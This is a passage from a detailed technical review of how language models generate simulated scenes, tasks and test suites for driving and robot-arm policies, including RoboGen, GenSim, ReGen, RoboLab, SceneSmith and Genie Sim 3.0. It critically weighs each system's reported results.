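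Scenic is hard for language models to write because few Scenic programs exist for them to learn from. Miceli-Barone, Lascarides and Innes (2023), in *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models*, found only 32 programs with English descriptions in Scenic's own collection. They used 16 as examples for GPT-4 and the other 16 to test it. If the code failed to run, the system sent the error message back to the model automatically. If it ran, a user watched the simulation and typed corrections, such as a request for only one other vehicle.

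GPT-4 got six of the 16 scenarios right after one turn of dialogue and eight after two. Further turns didn't help. It often confused the directions in which cars and pedestrians were moving, and it sometimes set requirements so tight that the sampler failed after 2,000 draws. The user was one of the researchers, so the test is weak evidence of how a newcomer would do.

The study also shows that translation takes judgement, because an English sentence leaves out details that the program must either specify or leave to chance. "The car overtakes the car in front" doesn't mention crossroads, but the speaker almost certainly doesn't mean overtaking in the middle of one. Unless the model excludes crossroads, some of the sampled scenes will take place at one.

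*ScenicNL* (Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues, 2024) translates California's reports of crashes involving self-driving cars into Scenic programs. It splits the translation into many small questions. The model plays three experts who discuss which objects matter, which details the report omits, and what distribution each missing detail should have. It then writes the program section by section, with similar programs as examples, while a compiler checks the unfinished code and returns any errors. Of the resulting programs, 90% had correct syntax. Simpler prompting methods with models of the time reached between 0 and 26%, but they had no compiler feedback, so it is hard to attribute the gap to the more elaborate prompting. Scenic experts rated the system's accuracy at 4.1 out of 5, but only on the easy reports. Each program took nearly two minutes to write.

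The most thorough comparison is *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), which tried 13 models with 14 ways of prompting. It collected 146 pairs of descriptions and programs and held back 30 for testing, ten at each of three difficulty levels. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Help in the prompt | Code compiles | Code produces a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
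| GPT-4o | None | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Three examples | 36.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | Three similar examples | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | Three similar examples, documentation and reasoning steps | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | Three similar examples | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Three similar examples | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three similar examples | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | Three similar examples | 83.3% | 76.7% |
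| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | Three similar examples | 90.0% | 83.3% |

Choosing relevant examples mattered more than model size. But the smallest model in the table also has the best figures, which is a reason to doubt them. Its simulations often left out key parts of the description or added things that weren't requested. Even a file that contains only comments will compile, so successful compilation doesn't show that generated code matches the description.

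Bauerfeind and colleagues therefore asked 11 researchers to rate simulations from five of the models. GPT-4o came first with 52.8 out of 100, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 88% of that score. The human-checked reference programs scored 93.8. Across the five models, the ratings came to 67% of the maximum for easy scenarios, 47% for medium ones and 24% for hard ones. These models are well behind current ones, so the absolute scores are probably out of date, but compile rates are still a weak measure.

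All of these translation experiments concern driving scenes, and there seems to be no comparable test for robot arms. Tabletop scenes would be easier to translate in one way, because nothing moves until the robot does, and much of the difficulty in the driving tests comes from scripting other vehicles. They would be harder in other ways, because there are fewer example programs to copy, objects sit on and inside one another, and the model would also have to supply an instruction and a success predicate, which a scene description alone doesn't contain.

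### Whether a program widens coverage

Although a program can generate endless scenes, sampling varies only what the programmer left open. In the tabletop program that is six numbers: two coordinates for the plate, two for the second bowl, the gap beside the plate, and the brightness. A million samples would explore those six numbers thoroughly, but none would put the first bowl to the right of the plate, because the code has `left of`. Zhao and colleagues vary more numbers than this program does, 25 in all.

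A better program would also vary which objects appear and how many there are. Scenic can pick an object's model at random from a list, as the original driving library does with 13 kinds of car, but someone has to write the list. An ordinary `if` statement can't depend on a random value when Scenic sets up a scene, so a simple program can't randomly decide whether to add a third bowl. The programmer can get around this by writing a list of separate scenarios for Scenic to choose from.

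A program can reliably produce a rare situation once a person has thought of it. Fremont and colleagues suspected that a car detector would struggle when one car partly hid another. The existing training images came from driving around a video game and taking pictures at intervals, which would have captured such overlaps eventually. The researchers wrote a program that produced them on demand, and the detector did significantly worse on those images. When they replaced some of the training images with images of overlapping cars, the detector improved on overlapping cars without getting worse on ordinary images.

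Having a language model write the code doesn't remove the problem, and can hide it. For a crash involving a cyclist, ScenicNL's model gave the bicycle's speed a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. In metres per second, Scenic's usual unit, this puts about 95% of the samples between 29 and 43 km/h. The tests would include almost no slow cyclists, although many real cyclists are slow. At least anyone who reads the code can easily spot and correct the guess.

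The crash reports themselves are a more promising source of variety because they record real events rather than imagined ones, but there is no obvious equivalent for household robots.

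## Letting a language model invent tasks and scenes

There are no crash reports for kitchens, but people have written a lot about what happens in them, and language models have learned from that text. A model can generate the steps for heating soup, such as pouring it into a bowl, putting the bowl in a microwave, closing the door, and setting the timer. Supporters of open-ended invention therefore want the model to create the situation instead of translating a person's description of one.

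*Towards Generalist Robots* (2023), a position paper, named this approach generative simulation. It proposes using large models to produce tasks, scenes and training signals in bulk, and leaving low-level control to policies that learn in the simulator. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) explain in *RoboGen* that language models can describe what objects are for and suggest tasks worth learning, but their training data contains little about forces and contact, so they can't work out the joint torques for rolling dough. A physics simulator can supply this physical information.

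The other argument is that creating tasks by hand takes a lot of labour. *GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier methods mostly varied the objects and their positions within a task. A person has to design each new task, code it and check that a robot can do it, so hand-built benchmarks usually stop at tens or hundreds of tasks.

The models can propose very specific tasks. RoboGen's list includes moving a clock forward for daylight saving, turning a globe until a chosen country faces the viewer, and opening a door partway for a chat. Varying the bowl scene would not produce any of these tasks, although it is less clear that robots need to be tested on them.

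### RoboGen, from a microwave to a trained skill

RoboGen has four stages, and the paper's own example, a microwave, shows how they fit together.

**Task proposal.** The program picks a robot and draws an object at random from a fixed list of household items. If it draws the microwave, it gives GPT-4 the object's category, a description of its moving parts (a hinged door and a timer knob) and one worked example. GPT-4 returns several tasks, such as heating a bowl of soup, each with a description of what the arm must do, any extra objects needed, and the joints involved. For legged robots and soft materials, the program instead gives GPT-4 example tasks drawn from a list of 11.

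To build the scene, GPT-4 names other objects that might be nearby. For each one, the program retrieves the ten closest matches from Objaverse, a library of more than 800,000 3D models. The library's labels are unreliable, so a second model captions a picture of each candidate and GPT-4 decides whether the candidate fits the task. GPT-4 then chooses each object's size and position and the starting state of its joints. A task about closing a window, for example, has to start with the window open. If two objects overlap, the program pushes them apart.

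To supervise training, GPT-4 splits the task into steps and picks a learning method for each. Motion planning works well for reaching the microwave door. Turning the knob suits reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical score. GPT-4 writes the reward function, the code that computes this score. For soft materials such as dough, a third method uses the simulator's gradients to improve the movement directly.

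The robot learns the steps of a task in order. For each step, the program runs the learning algorithm eight times, then starts the next step from the best end state. A task takes four to five hours on average, using eight processor threads. Across 69 tasks, the robot learned the skill in about 77% of training runs.

The reward function can only use quantities that the simulator reports, so it measures "heating soup" by whether the bowl is in the right place, the door is closed and the knob is turned.

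Wang and colleagues also inspected 155 generated tasks by hand. They found 13 with faulty scenes, including one that required loading paper into a printer whose tray couldn't move. They found six more errors in the training instructions. In one, GPT-4 had the joint angles of a folding chair backwards, so the reward for folding the chair encouraged the robot to unfold it. If a tester used the same reward code to score a policy, a robot that folded the chair correctly would fail.

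### GenSim and its task library

GenSim is narrower, since it runs on Ravens, a tabletop benchmark in which an arm with a suction cup picks up or pushes objects such as blocks, balls and bowls. But it defines each task as a program, so one task can produce any number of scenes. Each run places the objects differently and sets the instructions and goals to match.

The system has two modes. In goal-directed mode, the user names a target task and GPT-4 proposes simpler ones that would help a robot learn it. In exploratory mode there is no target, and the prompt asks for something that doesn't overlap with the existing tasks. An exploratory round works like this:

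1. The program shows GPT-4 the available objects, some good tasks, some bad ones with reasons, and the names of the tasks it has already invented.
2. GPT-4 describes a new task with a name, a sentence and a list of objects.
3. GPT-4 picks a few programs from the task library to use as models, then writes the code.
4. The system runs the code and checks that it can generate successful demonstrations.
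5. In the reflection step, the system asks GPT-4 three times whether the task is interesting enough to keep and whether the code does what the description says. The task enters the library only if the answers agree.

The library started with ten tasks written by people and grew to more than 100. Accepted tasks become examples for later rounds, so they influence what GPT-4 invents next. The prompt also includes the statement that tasks with more colours and shapes are interesting, which may be one reason so many of the results involve matching things by colour.

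The reflection step can catch both duplicate tasks and bugs, as one rejected task shows. GPT-4 had proposed taking four coloured L-shaped pieces out of their slots and putting them back in a set colour order from left to right. In one reply, it rejected the task because the library already had a very similar one. In another, it found a bug: the code placed the slots at random and never checked which was furthest left. But the same model wrote and judged the task, so it may well repeat its own mistakes. The code still contained basic errors, and some tasks needed filtering by hand.

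### GenSim2 and the systems that followed

All of GenSim's tasks involve simple movements from above. *GenSim2* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to objects with moving parts, such as boxes with lids, which the gripper may have to approach from any angle. It generated more than 100 tasks, half of them with several steps.

GenSim2's main addition was GPT-4V, a model that can process images. After running the task code, GenSim2 gives GPT-4V a picture of the scene and the locations of key points on the objects. GPT-4V writes constraints on where the gripper should go, and a motion planner turns them into a movement. Without the pictures, success rates were much lower because the model had too little information about the objects' shapes.

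GenSim2 can make a long task in two ways. Working top-down, it invents the whole task, such as opening a box, putting a ball inside and closing it again, and then splits it into steps. Working bottom-up, it builds a library of single-step tasks and has the model combine some of them. The system could solve 68% of the bottom-up tasks but only 54% of the top-down ones when GPT-4 did the splitting. This is to be expected, since the bottom-up method reuses existing steps. However, it can't include a step that isn't in the library.

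The method began with RoboGen and the two GenSim systems, which newer systems have since replaced. Some successors keep the same outline. *ForeRobo* (2025), for example, still draws a random object and prompts GPT-4 to suggest what a robot could do with it. *AnyTask* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user start from either objects or a type of task. It writes the success check first and then uses it to guide the code for the starting layout, the reward and the scripted expert, so the different parts of the code are less likely to be written for different goals.

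In a larger change, coding agents, which run and revise code on their own, now build whole simulations. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. In one system it describes, Gym-Anything for Robotics, a separate agent tries to break each new simulation using only movements the robot is allowed to make. This agent found a real defect in about three quarters of the 25 simulations. A successful attack gives the developer a specific fault to fix, whereas GenSim's three votes provide only opinions about a task.

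### ReGen: starting from the behaviour

In *ReGen*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with something a robot does, such as a car stopping abruptly, and ask what could have caused it. They call this inverse design, after the engineering method of working back from a desired result to a design that produces it. They reason that a robot has relatively few behaviours, but each can occur in many situations. A car might stop for a red light, a pedestrian or a police car with its siren on.

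ReGen records the possible causes in a graph. Some nodes are events, others are entities such as vehicles, and the rest are properties such as whether a siren is on. To add a node, GPT-4o first proposes candidates, and a second prompt then discards the implausible ones. For the abrupt stop, ReGen works through five steps:

1. **Events.** GPT-4o suggests that a jaywalker stepped out, that debris lay ahead, or that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. Users can add ideas of their own. The second prompt keeps these three but rejects one of the users' suggestions, a jaywalker in another city.
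2. **Entities.** The paper's example list for CARLA, a driving simulator, offers a bicycle, a sedan and an ambulance. GPT-4o picks the ambulance for the emergency vehicle.
3. **Properties.** The siren can be on or off, and GPT-4o turns it on. It also proposes four starting positions for the ambulance and keeps one, behind the car in the next lane.
4. **Order.** GPT-4o writes a finite state machine, which here is a sequence of states that the simulation must pass through. The ambulance approaches while the car drives steadily, the ambulance gets close, the car brakes, the car stops, and the ambulance passes.
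5. **Numbers.** A short piece of code defines each state. "Ambulance approaching" is true when the ambulance is behind the car and moving. A constraint solver then looks for positions and speeds that allow the whole sequence. In this case the ambulance drives from (−25, 4) to (80, 4) at a speed of 40, in the simulator's units.

The simulation is valid only if it reaches the required final state. ReGen can also generate a reason for the ambulance being there, and it keeps adding earlier causes until the user stops it.

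#### Why this helps with rare events

Some simple probability shows why working backwards makes rare events easier to find. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the car on one drive in 1,000 and makes it stop abruptly 90% of the time. Suppose also that 0.5% of the other drives include an abrupt stop. Ambulances then feature in 0.1% of all drives, but their share of the drives with an abrupt stop is:

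(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 15%

These figures are invented, and GPT-4o doesn't do the calculation. Still, a request for "a new task" tends to produce a typical answer, while a question about an abrupt stop rules out most ordinary drives. With that question, the tester also knows what the car should do in the scene, which a request for a new task doesn't specify.

A tester can also edit the graph. If the car in front stops with its brake lights on, the tester can switch the lights off and keep everything else the same. If the driving model then fails to brake, it was probably relying on the lights rather than the other car's movement. This lets testers use invented scenes for the controlled comparisons that make fixed lists useful.

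The evidence that ReGen's scenes are harder than ChatScene's is mixed. ChatScene is an earlier system that uses a language model to generate dangerous driving scenes. For the comparison, Nguyen and colleagues had ReGen reuse ChatScene's dangerous behaviours, such as a pedestrian walking into the road, and change only the context. When the car met an obstacle while turning, ReGen's scenes led to collisions 83% of the time, against 70% for ChatScene's. In the other three types of scene, the two systems' collision rates were within two percentage points of each other. The researchers also checked by eye that no scene placed anything so close to the car that a crash was unavoidable, so a better driving policy could probably have prevented these collisions.

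Another experiment gave general models that take images and text three frames from a scene, along with the positions and speeds of everything in it. Each model was asked what the car should do. GPT-4o was right in 63% of ReGen's scenes, compared with 87% and 90% of scenes from two existing driving datasets. These percentages are rough because there were only 30 scenes from each source. The models often recommended braking when the right response was to change lanes. GPT-4o had also helped generate the ReGen scenes, so a model can apparently generate situations that it can't handle itself, which is encouraging for using language models as testers.

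### Ideas the simulator couldn't build

ReGen could do much less with robot arms. Nguyen and colleagues took ten reward functions from RoboGen, for behaviours such as opening a door, and generated five situations for each, ending up with 38 that worked. The reasons for opening a door included airing the room, letting a guest out and letting a pet in. But their setup in PyBullet, the simulator they used for arms, contained only rigid objects that couldn't move by themselves. The table shows what happened to some ideas the simulators didn't support, including one from the driving experiments.

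| Proposed situation | What the simulator lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot opens the door to let a pet in | Animals that move | The dog stays outside the door |
| The robot runs water to thaw frozen vegetables | Temperature | The vegetables appear, but nothing measures thawing |
| The robot opens a table's doors to fetch a pet toy | A cupboard that could hold the toy | No valid scene |
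| A tree falls in front of the car | A tree in the list of available objects | ReGen drops the event |

With these elements gone, many of the arm scenes differ only in which objects are present. Letting a guest out and letting a pet in require the same movement, and both scenes use the same reward function. In the taxonomy by Gao and colleagues, these differences are mostly visual, and a fixed list can already produce them by adding distractors. A dog by the door is a more sensible distractor than a random object, but opening the door is still the same task.

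Unusual ideas are probably the most likely to be lost this way, because developers usually build simulators for common situations. The cloth over the bowl, for example, needs a simulator that can model cloth. Choosing the right software partly solves this problem. RoboGen's simulator, Genesis, can model soft materials, and newer systems can switch simulators or write missing parts themselves.

Some scenes failed for a different reason. In one driving scene, a box fell off a truck and the car braked, as intended. But GPT-4o had also required the truck to leave the scene at the exact moment the car stopped, and the solver couldn't satisfy both conditions. Relaxing that requirement would have made the scene possible. A tester who looks only at the surviving scenes would not know that a reasonable one was missing.

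### From training data to a stress test

Most of these systems are meant to produce training data, and there is good evidence that they do this well. In the GenSim study, Wang and colleagues trained a policy on 70 generated tasks, adapted it with a small amount of real data, and tested it on 12 tasks with a real arm. It succeeded in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 39.2% for a policy whose simulated training used only human-written tasks. Policies that Gong and colleagues trained entirely on generated data succeeded in 44% of attempts on eight real tasks. ReGen is the exception, since its developers also intended it for testing robots.

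The purpose of the tasks affects which ones are worth keeping. A task that the system's own solver can't complete is of little use for making training data, because it provides no demonstrations. A tester might still want to keep it in case it is difficult rather than impossible.

Demonstrations can still help a tester rule out impossible scenes, provided the scripted expert and the policy under test use the same robot. RoboGen's arm has a suction cup, and lifting an object with it doesn't prove that a two-fingered gripper could. The expert may also read object positions directly from the simulator, which a VLA can't do.

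RoboGen trains a new controller for each task, and for arms this controller takes the positions and joint angles of objects as input. To stress-test an existing policy on the generated tasks, a tester has to connect the policy to them. If that policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), it needs images from familiar camera viewpoints and a robot that accepts its actions.

The task also has to be one the policy could reasonably be expected to do. A policy trained to move bowls will probably fail to set a clock, but this only confirms that its training didn't cover clocks. It would be more informative to ask the language model for new circumstances in which someone might put a bowl on a plate, then compare the policy's results with those in the ordinary scene. ReGen's method suits this because it keeps the behaviour fixed and changes the situation around it.

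A stress test also needs a success predicate separate from the reward function, which may give points for partial progress. Li and colleagues warn that if the same model writes the task and the check, both can contain the same misunderstanding. They suggest having people write separate checks for a sample of accepted tasks, to estimate how many the system wrongly accepts. This would take much less work than checking everything by hand.

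If the generator adjusts its tasks to the policy's results, the tester also needs a separate set of tasks. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) points out that a curriculum based on the learner's own success can become easier without improving the ability that matters. A rising score might then reflect easier tasks rather than a better policy.

In *SceneSmith* (2026), a language model takes a request such as finding a fruit and placing it on the table, and describes different rooms where this could happen. SceneSmith builds the rooms, and an existing pick-and-place policy attempts the task in each one. An automated evaluator then looks up object positions and inspects rendered images to decide whether the robot succeeded. Nobody has to write a success predicate for each room, but the evaluator isn't deterministic, so it could score the same rollout differently the second time. When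 two policies have similar scores, a tester would need to check that the difference doesn't come from the evaluator.

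## Language-model agents that build test suites for existing policies

Three systems from 2026 use language models to build tests for existing policies: SceneSmith, NVIDIA's RoboLab, and Genie Sim 3.0 from the robot maker AgiBot. Their developers all want to replace the slow work of designing scenes by hand, but the systems automate different parts of that work, and readers can easily credit the language model with tests that people wrote.

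### Scenes, tasks and environments in RoboLab

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, object that benchmarks such as LIBERO train and test policies in nearly identical simulated scenes. They only test policies whose robot training came from DROID, a large set of recordings from real arms, and use simulation purely for the test. RoboLab builds each test in layers:

- A scene lists the objects and gives each one a position and an orientation.
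- A task adds an instruction and a success predicate.
- An environment adds the robot, the cameras, the lighting, the background and the policy's inputs and outputs.

For the bowl task, the scene file specifies where the bowl and plate are, and the task file adds the instruction "put the bowl on the plate". The tester picks the arm and the lighting only when the test starts, so the same task can run on another robot, or against ten backgrounds, without anyone rewriting it.

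A language model can write the scene and the task. To make a scene, the program works through a loop:

1. The user gives a theme, such as "messy counter". The model receives the names and sizes of all available objects and returns a plan that says which objects to use and which go in, on or around others.
2. A solver turns the plan into coordinates. It places a plate before the banana that goes on it, and moves overlapping objects apart.
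3. The simulator runs for 300 steps under gravity. An object that moves more than about 2 cm counts as unstable.
4. If something is unstable, the program tells the model what happened, for example that an apple fell off a plate and moved 15 cm. The model then revises the plan.

The loop for tasks is similar. The model receives the objects in the scene, some example tasks, a library of success predicates and sentence templates for the skill to be tested. It then writes the task as code. The program checks the syntax, then checks that the task uses only permitted objects and that anything meant to go inside a container fits. If a check fails, the program sends the model the original prompt, the faulty code and the error message, with a request to fix the code.

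These checks would catch a melon that is too big for the bowl. But no robot attempts the task, so an object that is out of reach or too wide for the gripper could still pass. Yang and colleagues tell users to review the model's output.

Yang and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI model, write 812 tasks for 59 scenes and then compare each instruction with its success code. The model rated 76% of the tasks fully aligned and 23% partly aligned. Tasks that depend on colour had the lowest rate of full alignment, at 57%. These ratings are weak evidence because the model was judging its own work, and Yang and colleagues don't report how any policy scored on the tasks.

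### The 120 hand-written tasks

The published scores come from RoboLab-120, a human-written suite. Its tasks are tabletop pick-and-place, with an average of nine objects in the scene. A task's difficulty score is its number of subtasks plus a weight for the hardest skill it requires, from 0 for recognising an object to 3 for turning one over. For example, moving two objects to places described by their position has two subtasks and a skill weight of 1, so it scores 3, which counts as moderate.

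NVIDIA keeps a public leaderboard. The table shows some of the leaderboard's success rates in early December 2026. The last five rows are the policies in the original study.

| Policy | All 120 tasks | 64 simple | 39 moderate | 17 complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.0% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 50.6% |
| BiMind v0.5 | 49.2% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 32.4% |
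| π0.5 | 28.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 2.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | 8.8% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| PaliGemma | 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0.0% |

The top two entries are language-model agents, and BiMind v0.5 is the best VLA. AMP1's score also helps show that the tasks are possible. AMP1 attempted each task 25 times and succeeded 2,579 times in total, so it must have completed 104 or more of the 120 tasks at least once. If it used the same arm as π0.5, most of π0.5's failures were on feasible tasks.

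*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at Galbot, supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, controlled the arm directly on ten RoboLab tasks and succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 18.

Besides success rates, RoboLab reports partial credit for steps such as grasping the right object. On complex tasks, π0.5's failed attempts still earned 35% of the available credit, which suggests that it often starts well and goes wrong later. RoboLab also logs mistakes, including those in successful rollouts. In one such rollout, the robot also dropped an orange into the bin, although the task didn't call for it.

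#### Which parts of the scene matter

Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions in two easy tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting both a banana and a cube in a bowl. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Variation | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Different table textures | 87.5% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Objects moved by up to 10 cm | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
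| Objects moved by up to 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| External camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

They conclude that the models were robust to changes in lighting. That conclusion fits π0.5, but π0 never succeeded with strong shadows.

For the camera and object positions, they used a Bayesian method to find out which changes matter most. It starts from the rollouts that succeeded and works out what the conditions were likely to have been:

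p(θ | success) ∝ p(success | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ is a condition, such as how far the camera has moved, and p(θ) is how often the tester tried it. Suppose a tester moves the wrist camera by 0 to 10 cm, with every distance equally likely. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time below 5 cm and 20% of the time above it, then 80% of all successes come from shifts below 5 cm. If moving the camera made no difference, that share would be 50%. The more the successes cluster near the camera's normal position, the more sensitive the policy is to moving the camera.

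A neural network estimates the whole curve instead of two halves. It can handle several conditions at once, including non-numerical ones such as the material of the table. It also corrects for the tester having tried some conditions more often than others.

For every policy in this analysis, successes clustered tightly around the wrist camera's normal position but spread more widely around the external camera's. This fits Fei and colleagues' finding on LIBERO-Plus that OpenVLA-OFT performed much better with a moved main camera if it also had a wrist camera. Both results suggest that these policies rely heavily on the wrist camera's close-up view.

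The camera tests ran for only ten episodes each, which is very little data for fitting a neural network. The measure of camera movement adds metres to radians, so a shift of 10 cm counts the same as a turn of about 6°, and the result can't show which of the two hurts performance. Successes peaked when objects were about half a metre from the robot's base, which Yang and colleagues think probably reflects the arm's reach. Some failures at other distances may therefore be due to the arm rather than the policy.

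#### Agreement with real robots

Yang and colleagues tested whether RoboLab predicts real-world performance by comparing it with RoboArena, a crowdsourced platform for testing policies on real robots. On RoboArena, people compare two policies without knowing which is which, and the platform converts their preferences into Elo ratings. Four policies, π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and PaliGemma, had scores on both benchmarks. Both benchmarks ranked them in the same order, so the rank correlation was 1.00. The correlation between the scores was 0.68.

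Four policies can be ranked in 24 orders, so a perfect match would happen by luck about 4% of the time. A bigger worry is that the real-world order may itself be unreliable. *AnyRank* (2026) reanalysed about 5,100 RoboArena evaluations of seven policies and found that the top five were statistically indistinguishable. But π0-FAST was clearly better than π0, and π0 was clearly better than the version of PaliGemma on RoboLab's leaderboard, so at least that part of the order is reliable.

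This order is also easy to get right, since the three policies made average progress of 46%, 35% and 5% on their tasks on the real robots. Nobody has shown that RoboLab can correctly rank policies that perform similarly, and RoboArena doesn't yet have enough data on many such policies to provide a ranking to check RoboLab against.

In MESA, Wilcox and colleagues tested policies that had extra training in simulation and also found broadly the same order as RoboArena, with one pair swapped. Without this extra training, versions trained on real data had success rates too low to rank. RoboLab does better with such policies, perhaps partly because Yang and colleagues matched its cameras and lighting to the DROID recordings. However, all of RoboLab's agreement with real robots comes from the hand-written tasks, so it doesn't validate the tasks that o1 wrote.

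### From a sentence to a furnished room in SceneSmith

SceneSmith leaves far more to the models. It builds a home in stages: the floor plan, each room's furniture, objects on the walls and ceiling, and then the small objects on each shelf and table. At every stage, a model that can read images plays three roles. The designer places objects, using tools that also let it look at the result. The critic scores the scene and comments on it. The orchestrator accepts the scene or asks for another round, and it can restore an earlier version if the scores drop.

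Most objects are generated rather than taken from a library. When the designer requests a mug, one program makes a picture of it, another turns the picture into a 3D shape, and a model estimates the mug's mass and friction. After the objects are placed, an optimiser separates any that overlap, and the simulator lets everything settle under gravity.

*SceneSmith* reports an average of 71 objects per room, compared with 11 to 23 for earlier systems, and 96% of its objects stayed put in a physics test. In a user study, 205 participants judged its scenes more realistic than those of rival systems 92% of the time. They preferred scenes made with the critic to scenes made without it only 52% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaving the critic out cut the cost by 70%, but rooms then had 24% fewer objects.

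#### One task, many rooms

One of the test tasks is to move a piece of fruit from a bowl to a plate on the dining table. Before describing any rooms, the language model identifies the room and objects the task needs and any conditions that must not hold at the start, such as fruit already being on the plate. Every description meets these requirements, but the rest varies, including the style of the room, the kind of fruit and the other furniture.

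The evaluator agent first examines the simulator's final state. It can list the objects, measure the distance between a fruit and a plate, and check whether they touch and how much they overlap. If these checks are inconclusive, as they can be when one object is meant to be inside another, the agent looks at images from several angles.

The experiment used four tasks with 25 rooms each. The policy was a conventional motion planner, not a VLA. A model translated the instruction into a goal such as "on" or "inside", and the planner received a separate 3D point cloud for each object it might have to move. The planner succeeded in 16 of the 100 rooms. A deliberately worse version, which moved more abruptly and kept less distance from obstacles, succeeded in 12.

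The developers say this shows that the system can detect meaningful differences between policies, but the evidence is too weak to support that. In the most favourable case, the worse version failed in four rooms where the standard one succeeded, and never succeeded where the standard one failed. Even then, if the two versions were equally good, all four differences would favour the same version one time in eight by chance.

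The evaluator was more reliable, agreeing with a person in 299 of 300 judgments. These covered each room before the rollout and after each version's attempt. Always answering "not done" would have produced about 90% agreement, because most attempts failed and no task was complete at the start. But the evaluator recognised all but one of the roughly 29 successes and never accepted a failure.

For the other 84 rooms, the published results don't distinguish between a poor planner and an object that was impossible to reach. The developers also ran a learned policy that had never trained on SceneSmith rooms and showed it moving an apple from a bowl to a cutting board. They give no success rate, so SceneSmith has yet to produce a measured stress test of a VLA.

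### Instructions and scoring files in Genie Sim 3.0

*Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scene generator that combines a language model with random sampling. A user describes a scene in a chat, and the generator searches a library of 5,140 objects for suitable ones. The model writes a scene program with random functions that can change the positions, layout and choice of objects. Running this program repeatedly produces thousands of scenes within minutes. As with a Scenic program, the model is needed only once. The generator also outputs a list of the objects and their relations, such as which one is on or next to another.

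Once the scene is finished, a language model writes instructions that suit it, such as "pick up the yellow block" for a table of coloured blocks. For each instruction, it also writes an evaluation file that the simulator can execute, in a format called the Action Domain Evaluation Rule system. A vision-language model then receives the task's requirements and a series of images from the rollout. It decides whether the robot met the requirements and points to evidence in the images, which a person can check. Yin and colleagues report no comparison between these verdicts and human judgments.

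They used the platform to score four policies. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Suite | π0.5 | ACoT-VLA | GR00T N1.7 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction: choosing objects by colour, size, number and so on | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Robust: one condition changed | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Manipulation: opening doors, pouring, sorting packages | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Spatial: relative positions, ordering, stacking | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

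All four policies had extra training on data from Genie Sim, so these scores, unlike RoboLab's, don't measure how well a policy performs in an unfamiliar simulator. Even with this training, no policy scored above 0.3 on any task that involved stacking objects or putting them in order.

The Robust suite uses a fixed list of changes to the instruction's wording, the robot's starting pose, the background, the image quality or the camera position. As on LIBERO-Plus, changing the starting pose or the camera position lowered scores the most, while a new background lowered them by at most 0.04. π0 lost the fewest points on average, but only because its normal scores were low. All four policies lost between 15% and 18% of their normal scores.

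Yin and colleagues also compared simulation with a real AgiBot robot and found that the simulated scores explained 93% of the variation in the real ones. The 16 results behind this figure all come from π0.5, trained on four different sets of data and tested on four tasks. They are good evidence that the simulator shows which tasks are hard and whether more training helps. The comparison doesn't test whether the simulator would rank different policies correctly.

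### Who decides what can appear

Yin and colleagues argue that predefined instructions keep tests narrow. According to SceneSmith, building environments is no longer the main bottleneck for testing robots in simulation. If both are right, automation should free tests from the designer's limits. The table shows which choices each team made.

| Tests | People | Language model | Random sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
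| RoboLab, published scores | All 120 tasks and the conditions to vary | None of the tasks | Camera and object positions in the sensitivity tests |
| RoboLab, generated tasks | Object catalogue, skill categories, success predicates | Objects, layout plan, instruction, success code | Exact positions of loose objects |
| SceneSmith | Four tasks | Room descriptions, objects, furniture, layout | Small shifts in position and angle |
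| Genie Sim 3.0 | Object library, topics of the suites, five kinds of disturbance | Scene programs, instructions, evaluation files | Positions, layouts, choice of objects |

The most obvious limit is the object catalogue. RoboLab has about 300 objects, and its model can't put anything else on the table. Genie Sim's library is larger but still finite. SceneSmith loosens this limit by generating objects. When it was compared with a version restricted to a fixed library, participants preferred the original 64% of the time for realism and 67% for following the description.

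Even SceneSmith takes objects with hinges or drawers from a library, because current generators don't reliably make working joints. It treats cloth as a flat covering, and RoboLab uses only rigid objects. Neither can yet produce a scene with a cloth draped over a bowl, though language models can describe one.

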